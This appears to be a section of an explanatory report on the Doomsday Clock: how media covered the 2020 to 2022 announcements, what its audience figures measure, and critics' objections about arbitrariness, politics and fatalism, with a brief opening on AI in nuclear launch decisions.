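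AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a similar argument. It says it is unlikely that any government will let a machine decide to launch, but warns that AI may make humans more likely to start a nuclear war by encouraging arms races, causing miscalculations and speeding up events. AI might also give leaders more time to decide if it improved early warning and intelligence, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

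Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But human control could mean a commander who weighs the evidence or one who approves whatever the computer recommends.

Even a clearer promise would be hard to check. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) considers international limits on AI in this area unlikely because verifying them would be very difficult, even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but they would find it much harder to establish what software a rival uses or how much its officers trust it. Chatham House suggested that if nuclear-armed states could not agree on a joint declaration, each leader could declare separately that they did not intend to use AI in launch decisions. Such declarations would be easier to obtain than a treaty, but other countries would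 have to take them on trust.

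## How did the press, the public and critics receive the announcements?

News outlets covered the announcements widely, mostly reporting how close the Clock stood to midnight and discussing nuclear weapons, climate change and, in 2021, the pandemic. Disinformation was a secondary theme until 2022, and AI hardly appeared. Critics complained that the time is not based on any measurement, that the Clock combines dangers too different to add together, and that constant alarm leaves people numb or hopeless. The Clock attracts attention, but it is much less clear whether it changes opinion or policy.

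### What reporters led with

In January 2020 the main news was that the clock's hand had moved. AFP opened with climate change and a growing nuclear race, then said that information warfare, deepfakes, space weapons and hypersonic missiles compounded the danger. Eos also put nuclear war and climate first, but then quoted the board's sentence about a "threat multiplier".

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had put disinformation campaigns in the headline of its press release, alongside the nuclear threat and climate change. Few editors seem to have done the same in their headlines. The Bulletin's 2019 annual report reprints about a dozen, from outlets as different as Fox News and the Guardian, and none mentions disinformation or a new technology. Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show and an NPR comedy quiz also covered the Clock, so it reached people who don't follow arms control.

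A year later, reporters focused on the pandemic. Of the first twelve headlines in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2021 Doomsday Clock mentions*, four name COVID-19 or the pandemic and two more quote the phrase "historic wake-up call". The Canadian broadcaster CBC focused on climate change instead. Again, no headline mentions disinformation or AI, though some of the articles may have discussed them. None of the headlines names Squassoni. Connecticut Public Radio's advertisement for her February program with Herb Lin listed "pandemics fueled by misinformation and failed leadership" among the possible causes of catastrophe.

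In 2022 the hand had not moved for a second year running, so the press turned to the Clock's 75th anniversary and to Squassoni's remark that "steady is not good news". Wired, National Geographic and the Chicago Tribune all marked the anniversary with pieces on the Clock's history. The Washington Post put Squassoni's remark in a headline, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2022 Doomsday Clock mentions*. WTTW News used it near the top of its report, and it also appeared in The Independent's *Doomsday Clock* (2022) and in a Newsday column by Michael Dobie. Newsday called her co-chair, but WTTW News called her only a member of the Bulletin, and The Independent called her a professor. These differences may be one source of the later confusion about her role.

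Disinformation also got its best coverage that year. Ahmed's report for AFP opened by weighing vaccines against rising misinformation, and quoted Squassoni on information warfare rather than nuclear weapons. AI still got little coverage. The Independent listed it among the board's concerns of 2021, although that year's statement did not mention it. In the National Geographic article *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75* (Newcott, 2022), the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, named AI among several emerging threats, but the article did not explain the danger.

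### What the audience figures measure

In its annual report for 2020, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted 2,465 news stories about the January 2021 announcement, 2,017 of them in print or online and 448 on television and other broadcasts. It estimated that about 2 million people watched the livestream, which ran on 31 platforms. It also counted 14,700 mentions on social media, with an "estimated reach" of 841.6 million readers.

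The last figure is the least informative. Estimates of reach usually add up the followers of every account that posts something, whether or not they see the post, so somebody who follows ten of the accounts can be counted ten times. The Bulletin's figure averages about 57,000 readers per mention, so most of it probably came from a few accounts with huge followings, such as those of news organizations. It doesn't measure how many people read about the Clock, let alone how many took the warning seriously.

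Story counts are more reliable, and they fell sharply. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted 7,580 stories in the two weeks after the January 2020 announcement, 6,404 in print or online and 1,176 on air. The 2021 total was about a third of that. The two counts may cover different periods, however, and the 2021 announcement was less newsworthy because the Clock did not move, whereas in 2020 it had moved to a record. The 2021 announcement also competed with news of the pandemic and of a presidential inauguration a week earlier. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the public was tired of the Clock.

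The video audiences are even harder to compare. The channels the Bulletin listed for 2020 add up to about 2.9 million views, but one person can account for several views. The list also gives exactly 372,000 for both *Good Morning America* and ABC OnLocation, two outlets of the same network, so it appears to count one audience twice.

None of these numbers measures persuasion. To measure it, researchers would have to survey people before and after an announcement, or compare people who had seen the Clock with similar people who had not. The Bulletin itself published an essay, *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, in which Vaidyanathan (2022) urged it to study the Clock's effect on the public more systematically.

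Any effect on policy would be even harder to establish. The United States and Russia extended New START a year after the 2020 warning, but the change of US president is enough to explain the extension.

Alexandra Bell, who now heads the Bulletin, defends the Clock mainly for its reach. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), she doubted that a plain statement from a group of scientists would reach as many people. She is very likely right, because the Clock, unlike the statements, is simple enough to fit in a headline.

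### A time without a measurement

The most common objection is that the minutes and seconds don't measure anything. Gizmodo Australia called the measurement arbitrary and the Clock a Cold War relic, "interesting mainly as a curiosity". Six days after the 2020 announcement, Vaughan (2020), a doctoral student in international politics at Aberystwyth University, correctly noted in *The Doomsday Clock Robs Us of Political Agency. Apocalypse Is Not Inevitable* that the artist Martyl Langsdorf had chosen the original seven minutes because they "looked good". He suspected that the board had switched to seconds because it was running out of space. He wrongly said that the Clock is set by The Elders, the former leaders who joined that year's event.

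The problem with the Clock's scale is that its minutes, unlike degrees Celsius, need not all be the same size. Its arbitrary starting point is not a fatal flaw in itself, since zero on the Celsius scale is also a convention and thermometers still work.

Squassoni described the Clock as a metaphor and a warning. Dobie took a similar view in Newsday, calling the setting "a feel kind of thing" based on the opinions of very well-informed people, which readers were free to compare with their own. This view answers well the criticism that the board is passing off a guess as a calculation, but it doesn't explain how the board gets from its opinions to a particular number.

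The students in Vaidyanathan's essay got stuck on this point. Vaidyanathan, who worked as a research assistant to board member Scott Sagan, also coached Stanford's team for a college ethics competition. The team had to decide whether the board was acting ethically, and spent many hours in the Bulletin's archives. They agreed that the board had thought carefully about the state of the world, but they could not tell how many seconds the Trump administration had added or the Biden administration had taken off. Their captain, Sarah Yribarren, concluded that the board had worked out the general mood and "put a number for the vibe". She wanted a rubric that showed how events translated into seconds. When asked for her own setting, she laughed and suggested four minutes.

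The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had made a related criticism, and Bronson replied that Pinker should familiarize himself with the "painstaking and serious process" behind the clock's setting. Vaidyanathan noted that six motivated students had tried to do that and failed. A full rubric would probably be a mistake, because it would make the setting look more exact than it is. But the board could publish the range of times its members favored and briefly explain why they differed. That would show outsiders how far the final setting reflected agreement and how far it reflected compromise.

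### One number for very different threats

Nuclear war could kill most of its victims within hours or days, while climate change does its damage over decades. Yribarren thought combining the two threats made the Clock harder to interpret. A reader who commented on the essay wanted the board to drop climate change because it made the message "murkier".

Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate physicist at Oxford who spoke at the 2022 event, acknowledged in an interview with Eos that the board had no strict weighting for nuclear and climate risks and faced "some difficult issues" in combining a slow catastrophe with one that could unfold in minutes (Duncombe, 2022). He argued that climate change at its worst could do at least as much harm as a global nuclear war, so the board treated the two as roughly equal. He conceded that a single time would be a problem if one risk rose while the other fell,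 but said this had never happened. When the Soviet Union dissolved, for example, nuclear risk dropped while climate risk stayed the same, and the Clock moved back.

That example doesn't help much, because the board did not formally include climate change until 2007. The year 2021 came close to the case he was worried about, with some progress on arms control while carbon dioxide emissions rebounded. Other nuclear developments were bad, so the two risks did not clearly move in opposite directions, but a reader who saw only "100 seconds" would have learned nothing about either. The written statements treat each danger separately, but most people never read them.

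Pierrehumbert also told Duncombe that before moving the hand back on climate grounds, he would need to see a sustained fall in global emissions, driven by policies that could keep it going. If other board members agree, a major disarmament treaty might now move the Clock less than it would have in 1991.

Unlike the reader who wanted the clock to cover only nuclear weapons, Shapira (2026) questioned how the board ranks threats. Shapira, who interviewed the board's chair, Daniel Holz, after the latest announcement, asked why the board did not treat rogue AI as the most urgent danger.

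### Is the Clock political?

Newcott reported in 2022 that some critics dismiss the Clock as a political stunt. Mecklin said it had always been an alarm from scientists with a clear agenda against nuclear weapons. One of the Bulletin's founders had signed a letter urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan.

The board also reacts to particular politicians. Rühle (2017) noted in *The Trouble with Doomsday* that the board mentioned Donald Trump's rhetoric on nuclear issues when it moved the hand in 2017. In 2021 it treated Joe Biden's election as a reason for restraint. The board favors arms control and international agreements, and it tends to approve of leaders who do the same. A conservative reader could easily take its reactions to Trump and Biden for partisanship, but the Clock was furthest from midnight under a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, and moved closer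 under Barack Obama in 2015 and Biden in 2023.

Some people want the board to be more outspoken. Joseph Cirincione, a former president of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works on nuclear weapons, told 404 Media in January 2026 that the board should discuss Trump's mental condition. He predicted that it would not, because experts want to seem nonpartisan. Speakers at the announcement criticized Trump repeatedly but did not discuss his mental condition.

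### Fatigue and fatalism

Vaughan's deeper objection was that a clock makes disaster seem inevitable, because "sooner or later, all clocks strike twelve", and so gives people little reason to prevent it. He argued that political action could still avert every threat on the board's list. The New Statesman (2023) similarly complained that the 90-second setting encouraged people to hug their loved ones rather than do anything useful.

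Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018) went further, arguing that each change of the Clock brings a rush of articles featuring mushroom clouds and military parades, and that a public that feels threatened may be readier to accept a preemptive attack. The essay gave no example of this happening, and the Clock must be a very small part of what makes countries afraid of each other.

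The concern about distress is better founded. Vaidyanathan cited Adam Mount, a defense analyst who had written to people who had suicidal thoughts because they believed nuclear war was imminent. She also noted that images of floods can make climate change seem more important to people but leave them feeling less able to act on it. Neither example is about the Clock, but both are reasons to study its effects on people.

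Another worry was that people would stop listening. *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026), published on the conservative US site PJ Media, compared the Clock to a smoke alarm installed so close to the oven that it keeps going off and people take out the batteries. The reporter for 404 Media, who was far more sympathetic to the board, admitted to feeling "numb and cynical" after watching the announcements for a decade. Even Cirincione, who wants to keep the Clock because no other symbol has been nearly as successful, feared that it was losing its power this close to midnight, and asked what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean.

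"People call us the doom and gloom team," Squassoni told Erickson in 2022, but she said the board's members were fundamentally "very optimistic". Bronson made the same point about the clock, which she said was meant to alarm people into turning it back. It can move backward, and The Independent counted eight such moves by 2022. That answers Vaughan in principle, but only one of those moves came after 1991, so younger people have mostly seen the clock go forward.

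People also need something to do if they are to be optimistic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) asked people to share stories on social media about actions that inspired them, using the hashtag #TurnBackTheClock. This was friendlier than a countdown but unlikely to affect nuclear arsenals. Vaidyanathan thought ordinary people had more obvious ways to influence climate policy than nuclear policy, where they could mostly just vote and lobby. He did point to some successes by the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s.

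### Did the pandemic prove the board right?

In a 2021 University of Chicago podcast, Bronson said the board had received "a lot of chiding" for its 2020 setting. Wildfires in Australia and California followed, along with a pandemic that governments handled badly. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' annual report for 2020, she wrote that the skeptics' criticisms "now seem seriously misplaced". She argued that the 2020 statement had repeatedly stressed one underlying problem, politicians' erosion of science and international cooperation, and so had anticipated the later denial and delay.

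Her diagnosis had some merit, since governments largely failed to cooperate against a common danger within weeks of the board's warning. But the fires in Australia are poor evidence, because they had been burning for months when the board made its announcement. The pandemic also produced some cooperation, and in the same annual report Jerry Brown praised the scientists whose collaboration had produced vaccines at unprecedented speed.

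The pandemic has little bearing on most of the skeptics' objections. Tom Chivers, for example, had objected to the comparison with the Cold War. A warning as broad as the board's is also easy to confirm, because in most years some government will ignore its scientists and make a crisis worse.

Bronson was more careful when the podcast's host asked why the hand had not moved again in 2021. She said the board did not want to "double count", because it had already moved the Clock to 100 seconds in response to the warning signs. Her answer is consistent with treating the pandemic as confirmation of a weakness the board had already identified. The pandemic supports the low opinion of governments that the board held in January 2020, but it cannot show that 100 seconds was the right setting, or that two minutes would have been wrong.
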